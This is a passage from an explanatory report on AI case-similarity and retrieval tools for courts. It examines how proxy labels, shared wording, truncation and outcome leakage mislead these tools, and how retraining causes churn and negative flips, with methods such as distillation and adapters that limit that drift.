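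In an experiment on Indian Supreme Court judgments, whether a trained model outperformed BM25 depended on the proxy used for relevance. Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Prior Case Retrieval*, had Google's language model Gemini label pairs of cases by whether the reasoning in the earlier case supported the facts of the later one. They trained a model on 3,708 of these pairs, and it ranked cases better than BM25 when measured against Gemini's labels. When they switched to the dataset's official label, under which an earlier case is relevant only if the later judgment cites it, the model scored 0.177 and BM25 scored 0.195 on F1, which combines the share of results that are relevant with the share of relevant cases found.

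The two tests also drew on different pools of candidates, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole reversal, and neither label is a lawyer's judgment of similarity. Still, a high score on one proxy gives a court little reason to expect a high score on another, let alone on the legal criteria.

### Shared wording and settings

Under Chinese criminal law, stealing a credit card and using it is theft, so a judge deciding such a case will learn more from other theft cases than from credit card fraud cases. But the fraud cases also mention cards, shops and bank statements, while a relevant theft case may be about a stolen phone. A tool that compares cases by their words will tend to rank the fraud cases first. An encoder may do the same, unless it has been trained to give more weight to how the defendant obtained the card than to the card itself.

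Rampisela and colleagues measured how often the closest match in wording is the wrong paragraph. The EU court usually cites a particular paragraph of an earlier judgment, so their task is to find the cited paragraph using the citing one as the query, with the citation details removed. They compared the wording of 69 queries that legal experts had also checked with some 471,000 candidate paragraphs. They used ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the query. For about 67% of the queries, some paragraph outside the relevant set scored higher than every relevant one.

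That figure is not an error rate for search tools. Each query has a handful of relevant paragraphs and hundreds of thousands of others, so some of the others will score high by chance. The measure also favours long paragraphs, which have more room to contain the query's words in order. A paragraph that no one has judged counts as irrelevant, even if it states the same rule. Rampisela and colleagues conclude only that a search cannot rely on similar word order alone.

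Wording can still be a very good clue to relevance. On the same task, TF-IDF, which ignores word order, placed a relevant paragraph among the first ten results for 78% of the queries in the development set. In the Indian study, TF-IDF on the full text outperformed the four-stage system that Sha and colleagues built, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result) of 0.74 compared with 0.61. This may be partly because the study uses citations as labels for similarity. A judge who cites a case often repeats its language, so shared wording predicts a citation better than it predicts legal similarity.

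In an older experiment on Chinese criminal cases, 72 participants highlighted the text they used to decide whether two cases were relevant to each other. Some were trained in criminal law, some in other branches of law, and some had no legal training. The researchers compared the highlights with the word weights in TF-IDF and BM25, which are based on word counts, and with the attention weights in BERT, an early neural language model that they had trained on 73 queries from LeCaRD. BERT's weights matched the highlights more closely than the word-counting methods' weights did, especially on the query. But both kinds of model matched the highlights of participants without legal training more closely than those of the lawyers.

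When BERT's relevance predictions were wrong, its attention weights on the candidate case were further from the readers' highlights. The researchers then trained these weights on the lawyers' highlights, using only 12 queries with 48 candidates. BERT's predictions from the facts and from the court's opinion generally improved. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were small and attention weights do not necessarily show what a model relied on. But they suggest that BERT had not learned from relevance labels alone where a lawyer would look.

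### Similar facts and similar reasoning

If shared settings mislead, similar legal reasoning may be a safer sign of relevance than similar facts, and a result from Sha and colleagues seems to confirm this. Their dataset divides each judgment into parts, including the facts, arguments, statutes, precedents and ratio (the legal ground of the decision). They took 807 queries with 5,184 relevant pairs, in which the query judgment cites the earlier case, and 5,181 hard negatives, which are pairs that look similar but have no citation. They then scored how much each comparison of parts contributed to a pair's overall similarity.

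Among the relevant pairs, comparing ratio with ratio had the highest average importance, at 3.38. Among the hard negatives, comparing facts with facts had the highest, at 2.35. Sha and colleagues infer that matching facts do not necessarily indicate legal relevance. They don't explain how they produced the importance scores, which makes the numbers hard to interpret, but the way they chose the hard negatives is a larger problem.

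The researchers ran BM25 on the separate parts of the judgments and kept the highest-ranked cases that the query did not cite, so these cases were selected for matching wording. This selection alone can make similar facts look like a sign of irrelevance. Suppose a query has 1,000 uncited cases whose fact similarity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and its cited cases are spread the same way, so fact similarity is unrelated to relevance. If a researcher keeps the six uncited cases with the most similar facts, roughly the number per query in the Indian data, all six will score above 99, while the cited cases will average about 50.

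Sha and colleagues do not specify which parts of the judgments this search used. If it relied heavily on the facts, the selection alone could make facts rank highest among the hard negatives. If it also matched ratio with ratio, it raised the hard negatives' ratio scores too, and the real difference between cited and uncited cases is larger than the figures show.

The finding about relevant pairs ranks the comparisons within that group, so it does not depend on the hard negatives. But the citation may have produced it, because the later judge had read the earlier case and relied on its reasoning, so the two ratios would share language even if the disputes had little else in common. The two rankings also do not compare the groups with each other. Facts came first among the hard negatives, with an average of 2.35, but they may have mattered more among the relevant pairs, where their average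 could have been anything up to 3.38.

Other results in the same study suggest the opposite. When Sha and colleagues searched the collection by one part at a time, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.34 for matching facts with facts and 0.31 for matching ratio with ratio. They also fitted a logistic regression to 1,727 relevant pairs and 8,635 others, weighting several similarities to predict relevance. Fact similarity received the largest weight in favour of relevance.

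Rankers trained to separate the cited cases from hard negatives reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 in internal tests on restricted sets of candidates. In the official test, their score fell as low as 0.14, against 0.48 for BM25. Apparently, the features that distinguish relevant cases from these hard negatives do not reliably distinguish them from the rest of the collection.

So the study supports the claim that similar facts are not enough to establish relevance, but not the stronger claim that they count against it. Its finding on statutes looks somewhat firmer. Similarity between the statute parts had almost the same average importance for relevant pairs (1.65) as for hard negatives (1.67), and statute-only comparisons counted slightly against relevance in the final system. The selection could have affected these figures too, but they are another reason to be cautious about using shared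 statute articles as proxy labels.

### One decisive fact among many

A legal rule can make a case depend on a single fact, while a similarity score usually adds up many. Take a lender who sues after the time limit. In many legal systems the claim survives if the borrower acknowledged the debt in writing, because the acknowledgment restarts the clock. Suppose an encoder recorded 50 facts about such a dispute, each as +1 or -1, and one of them was the acknowledgment. Earlier case D matches the pending case on everything except the acknowledgment. Earlier case E matches on the acknowledgment but differs on ten incidental facts, such as the amount and the bank. Their cosines with the pending case are:

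- D: (49 - 1) / 50 = 0.96
- E: (40 - 10) / 50 = 0.60

The tool ranks D far ahead, although E is the case with the same answer to the decisive question. To correct this, the encoder has to record the acknowledgment with a larger number. If its size is k instead of 1, the cosines become:

- D: (49 - k²) / (49 + k²)
- E: (29 + k²) / (49 + k²)

E overtakes D when k² is greater than 10, so the acknowledgment has to be more than about 3.2 times as large as each of the other facts.

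An encoder can learn to give an acknowledgment a large weight if enough labelled pairs depend on acknowledgments. But the right weight changes from case to case. If the lender sued in time, the acknowledgment hardly matters, and an encoder that still weights it heavily will produce wrong matches. The encoder has to identify from each text which fact the dispute depends on, which is difficult even with a good description of the case. *Boosting legal case retrieval by query content selection with large language models* (2023) describes the queries in this field as long and noisy, with the important content thinly spread.

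The same thing happens with whole legal issues. Rampisela and colleagues use the example of *Bosman*, the EU court's ruling on football transfers, which deals with at least four issues: whether the court had jurisdiction, whether the free movement rules bind private bodies, what counts as an obstacle to free movement, and whether the ruling applies to earlier transfers. A lawyer may need it only for the last. If a tool makes one embedding for the whole judgment, the rest of the text can dilute the passage on earlier transfers. Making a separate embedding for each paragraph avoids this, but the tool may then match a case on one stray passage.

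### Truncated text

The judgment in a dismissal case might begin with several pages on the employer's structure and the procedural history, and only mention on page nine that the employee had reported a safety defect the week before. If the model accepts only the first two pages, the tool will match the case with routine dismissals. Better labels cannot fix this, because the decisive fact is missing from the model's input.

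*Incorporating Structural Information into Legal Case Retrieval* (2023) describes this kind of cutting as usual among neural methods at the time. Rampisela and colleagues did it too, and their results give a rough check on how much it harms retrieval. They took the first 50 results from TF-IDF and reordered them with three neural models that had not been trained on the dataset. Each model accepted at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The average candidate judgment had about 3,800 words, so a model received less than a seventh of it. The average paragraph had 83 words and normally fitted. The scores are for the first ten results, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

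| Ranking method | Whole judgments | Single paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF alone | 0.447 | 0.625 |
| reordered by LegalBERT | 0.307 | 0.456 |
| reordered by SAILER | 0.312 | 0.430 |
| reordered by BGE | 0.262 | 0.583 |

BGE, a general-purpose model that processes both texts together, worsened the ranking of whole judgments by 41% but that of paragraphs by only 7%, as one would expect if truncation caused most of the decline. LegalBERT and SAILER, both pre-trained on legal texts, worsened the rankings by roughly 30% at both levels, so their main problem must be something other than truncation. Comparing the two levels is an imperfect test because finding a judgment and finding a paragraph are different tasks.

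The Indian study also suggests that truncation is only part of the explanation. Sha and colleagues' first model had the same limit of 512 tokens, and their second covered longer passages in overlapping windows. F1 on the citation labels rose from 0.177 to 0.197, about level with BM25. But the second model was also trained on about nine times as many pairs, so even this small gain may not come from the longer text.

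Summaries can omit the same facts, and the omission is harder to notice. *REAKASE-8B* (Tang, Qiu et al., 2025) shortens Canadian judgments by having GPT-5 summarise the background section, which can run to thousands of words, in 50 words. GPT-5 selects facts for the summary without seeing the case it will be compared with. If the summary leaves out the report of the safety defect, it will still read like a complete account of the dismissal.

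### Outcome information that a pending case lacks

Judges write a judgment after deciding the case, and the decision affects how they describe the facts. A judge who has rejected a plea of self-defence may describe the victim's raised arm in half a sentence or leave it out, while one who has accepted the plea will probably describe it in detail. A model trained on finished judgments can therefore learn to match cases by how judges describe the facts once they know the result. This does not help with a pending case, where the court has only the parties' competing versions.

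In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) regard the facts in existing datasets as partly an after-the-fact justification that contains superficial signs of the outcome. They suggest building datasets from the parties' briefs instead.

The court also adds citations while working on a case. When Rampisela and colleagues left the names and numbers of cited cases in the query paragraphs, TF-IDF scored 3% higher at finding the cited case, and the other three word-based methods scored 18%, 19% and 26% higher. All four methods became worse at finding the exact paragraph, perhaps because these details add noise. A tool can therefore perform better or worse in testing on queries with such details than it would on a new case.

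*REAKASE-8B* contains an example of a distinction that a similarity tool ought to make, and also of this problem. The query is a Canadian immigration case about a man whom an official had found inadmissible for belonging to an organisation. He had made payments to it under pressure, and the case turned on whether that pressure amounted to duress. Two earlier cases concern the same section of the statute:

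- In one, the applicant had served in Iranian intelligence and claimed that he had been coerced. The court set aside the official's decision for failing to assess the duress claim properly.
- In the other, the court set aside a decision mainly because the official had ignored evidence and withheld documents, which made the procedure unfair.

The full model retrieved the Iranian case and left out the procedural one, but it did the opposite without generated reasoning. The query and the Iranian case had different outcomes, so the full model did not simply match outcomes. Tang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning allowed the model to identify a shared legal test, while statute and wording alone had led to the wrong match.

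The generated texts only partly support this reading. Tang and colleagues write that both cases apply the test from *Ryan*, an earlier Canadian judgment under which duress requires imminent danger. *Ryan* appears in the generated reasoning for the query but not in that for the Iranian case. According to the reasoning generated for the procedural case, the applicant had been compelled to do minor tasks, so that case also involves some coercion. It counts as a wrong match because the query does not cite it.

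The bigger difficulty is that the model distinguished the two candidates with the help of the query's own judgment, which would not exist while the case was pending. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5 the facts, issues and final judgment of each case, including the query, and asked it to explain how the judgment follows. The reasoning for the query ends with the dismissal of the application. The issues also came from the judge's analysis. Tang and colleagues extracted the sentences in which the judge cites an earlier case and masked that case's name.

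The average benefit of the reasoning was also smaller than the example suggests. On a 0-to-100 measure of the first five results, adding reasoning raised the score from 53.8 to 54.5 on one Canadian dataset and from 48.6 to 52.0 on another. Most of the improvement over the untrained base model, which scored 37.8 and 36.4, came from training without reasoning.

The ratio in the Indian study has the same limitation, since a pending case has no ratio yet. A judge would have to compare the facts of the pending case with the ratios of earlier cases. When Sha and colleagues tried this with BM25, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for matching facts with facts.

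### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can give the right answer while relying on something with no legal weight. The direct evidence comes from a related task, outcome prediction. Valvoda and Cotterell trained models to predict from the facts of a case which articles of the Convention the European Court of Human Rights would find breached. They then asked whether the training cases that most affected a prediction were the precedents the judges had relied on.

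Retraining the model once for each of some 8,000 training cases would have taken too long, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

influence of z on z′ = -∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss on training case z, and ℓ(z′) is its loss on test case z′. The gradient, ∇, lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and ᵀ turns that list from a column into a row so that it can be multiplied. H describes how the training loss curves around the trained model. The result estimates how the loss on z′ would change if z counted slightly more in training.

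They compared these scores with the judges' use of precedent, both for the cases a judge had cited and for all earlier cases in which an applicant had claimed the same articles. They called a precedent "applied" if its outcome was the same as in the new case and "distinguished" if it differed. The highest correlation for any type of precedent was 0.18, for applied precedents in which the court had found a breach. For distinguished precedents, the correlations ranged from -0.03 to 0.02.

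The more accurate models did not follow the judges more closely. The simple models in the table predict only whether there is a breach. The joint models also distinguish rejected claims from claims that nobody made.

| Model | F1 on outcomes | Overall correlation with precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.137 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.157 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.084 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.085 |

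The low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Judges cite only a few of the thousands of available cases, and a correlation with something so rare stays low even when the agreement is good. The method may also produce part of the advantage of applied over distinguished precedents, because a training case with the same outcome tends to push the prediction towards the correct outcome whatever its legal content. These objections apply less to the comparison between the models, since all four used the same cases, but it covers only four models with similar accuracy. It is enough to show that models that predict better do not necessarily use precedent more as lawyers do.

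A similarity tool does not predict outcomes, so the result for outcome prediction does not carry over to it directly. The closest parallel is in LeCaRDv2, where ranking cases by shared charge alone did nearly as well as the best trained system, although the experts who judged relevance had considered much more than the charge.

### When experts disagree as well

Defenders of these tools can reply that lawyers also disagree about similarity. The specialists who graded LeCaRDv2 reached only moderate agreement. In *LegalPincite*, two legal experts decided whether one paragraph contained the rule stated in another, which is a narrower question than whether two cases are alike, and their kappa was 0.42. It seems unfair to count a match as the tool's error if one expert would reject it and another would accept it. Judges can also be drawn to superficial analogies.

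This reply has some merit. Suppose two experts each depart from the usual reading of the criteria on 10% of pairs, independently of each other. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. A tool that agrees with one expert on 82% of pairs therefore does so as often as the other expert does, and a single disputed match is weak evidence against the tool. The disagreement may also be about the criteria rather than the cases, because the expert may read China's Article 1 with "and" while the tool's labels were based on the "or" reading.

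But the reply works only if the tool's disagreements with experts resemble the experts' disagreements with each other. Two lawyers may disagree about many things, such as how serious an injury was or how broadly to state an issue. If nearly all the tool's disputed matches pair cases with the same setting but different defences, as in the invented bar fight, chance is a poor explanation, even if the tool agrees with lawyers as often as they agree with each other. A court therefore learns more from sorting the disagreements by type than from counting them. Tests that change one detail of a case at a time can help with the sorting.

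Pairs on which all the experts agree are also informative. If three specialists independently reject a match that the tool proposes, the match is hard to defend as one side of a reasonable debate. But agreement is good evidence only among people who know the criteria and have not all learned the same shortcut. In the experiment with 72 participants, people without legal training agreed with each other more than some of the lawyers did, because they made the same mistakes.

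Some legal criteria leave little room for disagreement. A careful reader can usually tell from the file whether an appeal disputes the date from which Brazil's SELIC rate applies. If a tool places an appeal under that theme and the appeal never mentions the date, one lawyer's objection is enough to show an error, even if lawyers often disagree about broader resemblance. To correct the error, a developer still has to find out whether the label, the wording or a missing page caused it.

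## How retraining changes which cases count as similar

Once developers know why a tool keeps producing a wrong match, they usually retrain the model with better labels or longer texts. But retraining also changes judgements on pairs that nobody had complained about. The tool can improve on average while some appeals drop out of groups where they belonged. Researchers have measured this mostly in image classification, question answering and sorting legal texts by topic. Their results show how an update can go wrong, but not how often this happens in tools that courts use.

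### A changed tool and a changed law

Behaviour drift is a change in a tool's outputs on the same cases after someone retrains or updates it. Concept drift is a change in the law or in the cases that makes an unchanged model out of date.

Suppose a precedent gives lodgers the same protection against eviction as tenants, and the supreme court overrules it. The next day, the tool still rates a lodger's case as similar to a tenant's, but that rating is now wrong because the law has changed, which is an example of concept drift. If the developer retrains the tool and it stops rating the two cases as similar, its behaviour has drifted as the law requires. If it also stops rating two tenants' cases about unpaid rent as similar, that part of the drift is unintended, because the ruling did not affect those cases.

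An amended statute can be harder to handle because it often changes the similarity judgement for only some pairs of cases. If a shorter time limit applies to loans made from 1 January, a loan from December and one from February may no longer be alike on the question of lateness, while two loans from December still are. The model has to take the date into account, but labels from before the amendment don't train it to do so.

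Legal changes also affect how a developer counts errors. Labels written before the overruling mark the lodger and the tenant as similar, so a test based on them counts the new version as wrong when it follows the law. Someone has to relabel the affected pairs before comparing the versions.

In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) tested how the age of training data affects models on six classification tasks, using UK legislation, EU legislation and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They sorted the training documents by date, trained one model on the older half and another on the more recent half, and tested both on later documents. The model trained on recent data did better on every task. For example, it had an F1 score of 75.0 when predicting which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights an applicant had invoked, while the model trained on older data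 scored 70.5. A model trained on both halves scored 75.3, so the older cases still helped a little.

Part of this ageing comes from changes in vocabulary rather than in the law. The vocabulary of the recent half was closer to that of the test documents, even among documents with the same label. Santosh and colleagues point out that tracing the effect to a change in the court's case law would require near-identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find.

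In one study, researchers tested their models only on later documents, because they saw little practical need for good performance on past ones. That makes sense for a classifier that sorts incoming texts. But a similarity tool compares a new case with an archive of old ones, so a better score on new documents doesn't show that it still judges the old ones correctly.

### One thousand pairs

Suppose a court has 1,000 pairs of cases that experts have labelled as similar or not, and the law has not changed. The old version of the tool is right on 910 of them. The new version loses 60 of these and gains 70 others:

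| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 60 | 910 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

After retraining, accuracy on the 1,000 pairs rises from 91% to 92%, a net gain of ten correct judgements, but 130 judgements change. The share of outputs that differ between two versions is called churn, and here it is 13%. The 60 pairs that the old version judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly are called negative flips.

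The two accuracy figures only loosely limit the churn. The new version could have corrected ten pairs and changed nothing else, for a churn of 1%, or corrected all 90 old errors and made 80 new ones, for a churn of 17%. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar case, in which accuracy rises from 90% to 91% and churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

Researchers report the rate of negative flips in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide the number of flips by the number of test items, which gives 6.0% here. More recent work on search and language models divides it by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 6.6%. The two rates differ more when the old version was less accurate. If the old version had got only 300 pairs right and the new version had got 60 of those wrong, the rates would be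 6% and 20%.

Yan and colleagues also compare the number of flips with the number expected by chance. If the two versions made their errors independently, the new one would be wrong on 8% of the 910 pairs, or about 73. The 60 flips are 82% of that. When Yan and colleagues trained the same image model twice on the same data, they found only about 30% of the chance figure, which would mean 22 flips here, so the invented update is disruptive by comparison.

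A court can measure churn without labels by running both versions of the system on its own files and counting the differences. To learn which differences are improvements, it needs people to read them. The court has to decide in its audit how many they must read before it can approve an update.

The simplest comparison for a tool that ranks cases is between the top of its old and new lists. If two top-ten lists share six cases, they contain 10 + 10 - 6 = 14 different cases, and their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. This figure ignores order, so if both lists contain the same ten cases, it is 1 even when a guiding case has fallen from first place to tenth. Losing a guiding case also lowers the figure by the same amount as losing one of several near-identical local judgments.

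### New data, new categories and chance

A larger training set normally reduces errors, but it doesn't prevent negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images per category, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of the test images went from right to wrong.

Adding categories did more damage. Yan and colleagues trained one model on 500 categories of images and another on those 500 plus 500 more, then tested both on images from the original 500. The error rate rose from 19.3% to 23.7%, with negative flips on 8.1% of the images. The second model had more wrong categories to choose from. The same difficulty arises with a classifier for Brazil's general repercussion themes whenever the court adds themes. If a new theme concerns interest on tax refunds, the retrained tool may wrongly move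 appeals there that it had correctly placed under an older theme on interest.

Judgements can change even if the developer trains the same model again on the same data. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and usually takes the examples in random order, and many settings of the numbers fit the examples about equally well. Yan and colleagues compared two image models that differed only in their starting numbers. Each was right on 78.3% of the test images, but the two models disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one model with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2% of the images, with no gain in accuracy.

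Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, anticipate churn before anyone chooses a replacement by looking at how much the near-equally good models disagree. A simpler check is to retrain once with nothing changed and count the differences. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) treats the difference between two such runs as the least to expect between two real versions.

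Retraining affects some cases more than others. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models are less likely to disagree on an input as their confidence in it increases. A pair of cases whose score lies just above the threshold can therefore stop counting as similar after a small adjustment, while a near-duplicate pair seldom will. The 2018 study suggests that models may also differ especially sharply on atypical examples with rare features. If that holds for judgments, these random changes affect a litigant with an unusual case more than one whose appeal resembles thousands of others.

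### A new base model

Developers usually start from a general encoder that someone else has trained on large amounts of text, and sooner or later they replace it with a newer one. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) measured what such a replacement loses in question answering. It compared BM25, the word-matching method, with three neural retrievers that replaced it, using three collections of questions. Every replacement found relevant passages for more questions than BM25 did, but lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions for which BM25 had ranked a relevant passage first.

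The losses were smaller across the top ten, ranging from 1.9% to 12.4%. On one collection, a replacement raised the number of questions with a relevant passage in the top ten from 1,600 to 2,959, but lost 63 of the original 1,600. Slightly changing BM25's own settings lost 20 or 23 of them.

Irankhah and Arif counted a question as a success if at least one relevant passage appeared. For one collection, whose questions combine evidence from several passages, they also applied a stricter test that required every relevant passage to be in the top ten. Under that test, the share of lost successes rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17%. A judge may also need several documents together, for instance when a precedent is useful only alongside the later judgment that limits it. A tool that still finds only one of the two would pass the easier test.

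Updates to language models also cause negative flips, which affects tools that use these models to summarise or compare cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of freely downloadable models. In one example, the old version correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and the new one answered "howler monkey". They looked for warning signs that would identify the answers likely to get worse, such as low confidence or a large difference between the versions' word probabilities. No single sign worked best across tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped.

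Checking for these signs also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which suppliers of hosted models generally don't give. With a hosted model, the court's developer sends a text over the internet and receives a summary or an embedding. If the supplier changes the model but keeps the product name, the tool's judgements change although nobody at the court has touched it. The court may then look for the cause in the cases or the law. To notice such a change, the developer can store the outputs for a small set of texts and regularly send the texts again. If an embedding differs by more than a rounding error, the developer has reason to ask the supplier what happened.

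### Old and new embeddings in one index

A tool's index consists of the stored embeddings of its archive. After an update, the new encoder embeds the query, but the index may still contain embeddings from the old one. The cosine formula will still produce a score, but it may be meaningless.

The invented assault cases show why. The old encoder stored the setting, the charge and the self-defence issue in that order, so the pending case Q was (3, 2, 1). Suppose the new encoder computes the same three numbers but stores self-defence first, which makes Q (1, 3, 2). If the developer encodes every case again, all the cosines stay the same. If the index keeps the old embeddings, the cosines of Q become:

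- with B, the bar fight without a self-defence plea: 7/14 = 0.50, down from 0.86;
- with C, the farm dispute with a self-defence plea: 8/√70 = 0.96, up from 0.60.

C now ranks first. It is the better match in law, but its ranking is an accident, because the calculation multiplied Q's value for setting by C's value for charge. Even Q's own old embedding would score only 11/14, or 0.79, against its new one.

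The result is usually easier to notice with real encoders. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained two face-recognition models independently and searched the old model's index with the new model's embeddings. Accuracy was 0%, compared with 59% when the old model produced both the index and the query embeddings.

A partly updated index may go unnoticed for longer. If a developer encodes the newest judgments first, searches will return plausible cases from the last few years, while older cases almost disappear from the results. A judge could mistake this for a preference for recent law, which the Chinese rules recommend for most types of case.

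### A threshold that no longer fits

Even a perfect ranking can produce wrong groups if the threshold stays fixed while the scores move. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 appeals against a theme, the scores are spread evenly between 0.60 and 1.00, and the 500 appeals above 0.80 form a group. The retrained version scores every appeal 0.05 lower, which leaves their order unchanged. Now only the 375 appeals that used to score above 0.85 join the group. The other 125 go ahead separately, although they rank just as high as before.

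Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would restore the old group in this example. An update normally shifts some scores more than others, so the developer has to set the threshold again from labelled pairs. Choosing a threshold that keeps the group at its old size is wrong whenever the law or the incoming cases have changed, because the right size has then changed too.

*Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, an undated post by Sift, which sells fraud scores to businesses, describes the same problem outside the courts. Most of the ways Sift's customers use the scores are sensitive to shifts in the score distribution, even when the new model is better.

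### When suggestions become labels

Drift can also build up over several rounds of retraining if the tool influences its own labels. A judge searches, reads the cases near the top of the list and cites one of them. The next version of the tool learns from that citation as if the judge had found the case independently.

Suppose two precedents, M and N, are equally good authority for the same point. Earlier judgments cite M 52 times and N 48 times, so the tool ranks M slightly higher. Each year 100 judges need one of the two, and 70 of them cite whichever is listed first. After one year the count is 122 to 78, and after three years it is 262 to 138. M now has nearly two-thirds of the citations, and a model trained on them will rank it further ahead. The judges did nothing wrong, since either precedent would do, but the figures would have changed in the same way if N had been the better authority.

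A case that never appears near the top of the results collects no new citations, and contrastive training may use it as a negative example. The developer's tests won't reveal the problem if their labels come from the same citations. The tool's measured accuracy may even rise as judges follow it more closely.

The same can happen with themes. If officials' confirmations of suggested themes become training labels, the next version will learn to repeat any mistakes they carelessly confirmed. Requiring judges to search also strengthens this loop, because more of them then see the tool's list.

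The loop's strength depends on how often judges cite a case only because the tool ranked it near the top, and the invented figures rest on an assumed rate. A judge who reads M and decides to cite it has added some information. To separate the judge's own assessment from the influence of the ranking, the court can record which cases the tool displayed and in what order, and the developer can give less weight to citations of displayed cases. Citations that the parties supplied are more independent, unless their lawyers used the same tool. New expert labels for cases that the tool ranked low are the best check, but they are expensive, and most of those cases will be irrelevant.

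### Training methods that limit drift

One way to reduce churn is to train the new version partly on the old version's outputs. Cormier and colleagues do this by changing the labels. In their set-up, a correct label y is +1 or -1, and the old model's output f has the same sign as y when the old model was right. The new label is:

- α × f + (1 - α) × y, if the old model was right;
- ε × y, if it was wrong.

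Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1, and Cormier and colleagues set both to 0.5 in their main tests. For a similar pair (y = 1), an old output of 0.6 gives a new label of 0.8. An old output of -0.4 gives a new label of 0.5, so training still corrects the error, but less strongly. Across three datasets and three types of model, training on these labels reduced churn by 14% to 46% and never lowered the new version's accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points.

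Copying the old model's outputs in this way is a form of distillation. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that it is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. A developer who sets how strongly to pull the new model towards the old one therefore also sets how much the tool's judgements may change.

Ordinary distillation also pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation puts more weight on the items that the old model got right. It adds this penalty to the usual loss:

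Σᵢ (α + β × cᵢ) × (nᵢ - oᵢ)² / 2

Here nᵢ and oᵢ are the new and old models' raw scores for item i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, moving a score by 0.2 costs 0.12 if the old model was right and 0.02 if it was wrong. Yan and colleagues tried several methods on an image model whose old version had an error rate of 30.2%:

| Method | Error rate of new model | Negative flips |
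|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Extra weight on items the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averaging 16 models | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Averaging 16 models in each version worked best because the random differences between training runs partly cancel out, but the court would then have to run 16 models for every search. Focal distillation reduces accuracy only slightly here because the new model had nothing new to learn. When the new model was larger and had more training data, focal distillation raised its error rate from 23.8% to 27.9% and reduced negative flips from 3.6% to 2.4%. That is about 11 fewer negative flips and 41 more errors per 1,000 images.

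If the law changes and the developer relabels the lodger and tenant pairs, the old model counts as wrong on them and the extra weight β no longer applies. But the basic weight α still pulls the new scores towards the overruled precedent, so the developer should exempt these pairs from the penalty altogether.

Santosh and colleagues tested ways to learn from new documents without losing what a model learned from older ones. Training on one period after another made the models fit recent data too closely. In repeated tests over successive periods, this method did better than ordinary training only on the UK legislation. Mixing stored older examples into each new round did better than ordinary training on all six tasks, though sometimes by less than half a point. In a court's tool, the stored examples would have to exclude pairs labelled under overruled law, or each round would teach the old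 rule again.

A system can also keep both versions and combine their lists. Irankhah and Arif scored each passage 1/(60 + rank) in each list and added the two scores. A case ranked fifth in both lists gets 2/65 = 0.031, ahead of a case ranked first in one and fortieth in the other, which gets 0.026. On one collection, this cut the lost successes from 97 to 23, but the net gain over the old system also fell, from 1,177 questions to 873. Showing the judge everything in both lists keeps every case the old version found. With the two lists that share six cases, the judge would have 14 cases to read instead of ten.

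### Compatible embeddings or a new index

A developer can avoid re-encoding a whole archive by training the new encoder so that its embeddings work with the old index. Shen and colleagues keep the old model's classifier, which sorted its embeddings into categories, and add a second loss that is small only if this classifier also works on the new embeddings. In face search, accuracy with the old index rose from 59% to as much as 71%. Re-encoding everything with a new model trained without this second loss gave 77%, so the best compatible model achieved about two-thirds of that gain. The method failed in some tests where the old and new models differed too much in design.

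Compatible embeddings solve the problem of the mixed index, but they don't make similarity judgements more stable. When Yan and colleagues tested this method, negative flips stayed at 6.4%, the same as with ordinary training. A court that wants fewer changed similarity judgements needs a different method.

An adapter is a small additional model that translates new query embeddings into the old encoder's space. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, reports that adapters keep 95% to 99% of the search quality of a full re-encoding with less than a hundredth of the computation. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) trains an adapter from stored embeddings alone, which would suit a court that has no access to its supplier's model.

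Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *When the Bill Falls* that such percentages use the wrong comparison. In one of their tests, the old model found 83.4% of the relevant documents and the new one 88.1%, so an adapter that reaches 94% of the new model's result is worse than not updating. The best of five types of adapter reached 64%. Across the model pairs tested, adapters did better than the old model only when both encoders came from the same family of language models, and then by a negligible margin. These results are much worse than Vejendla's, perhaps because the model pairs were less alike, but the objection applies even to his figures, because whether 95% is enough depends on how good the old model was.

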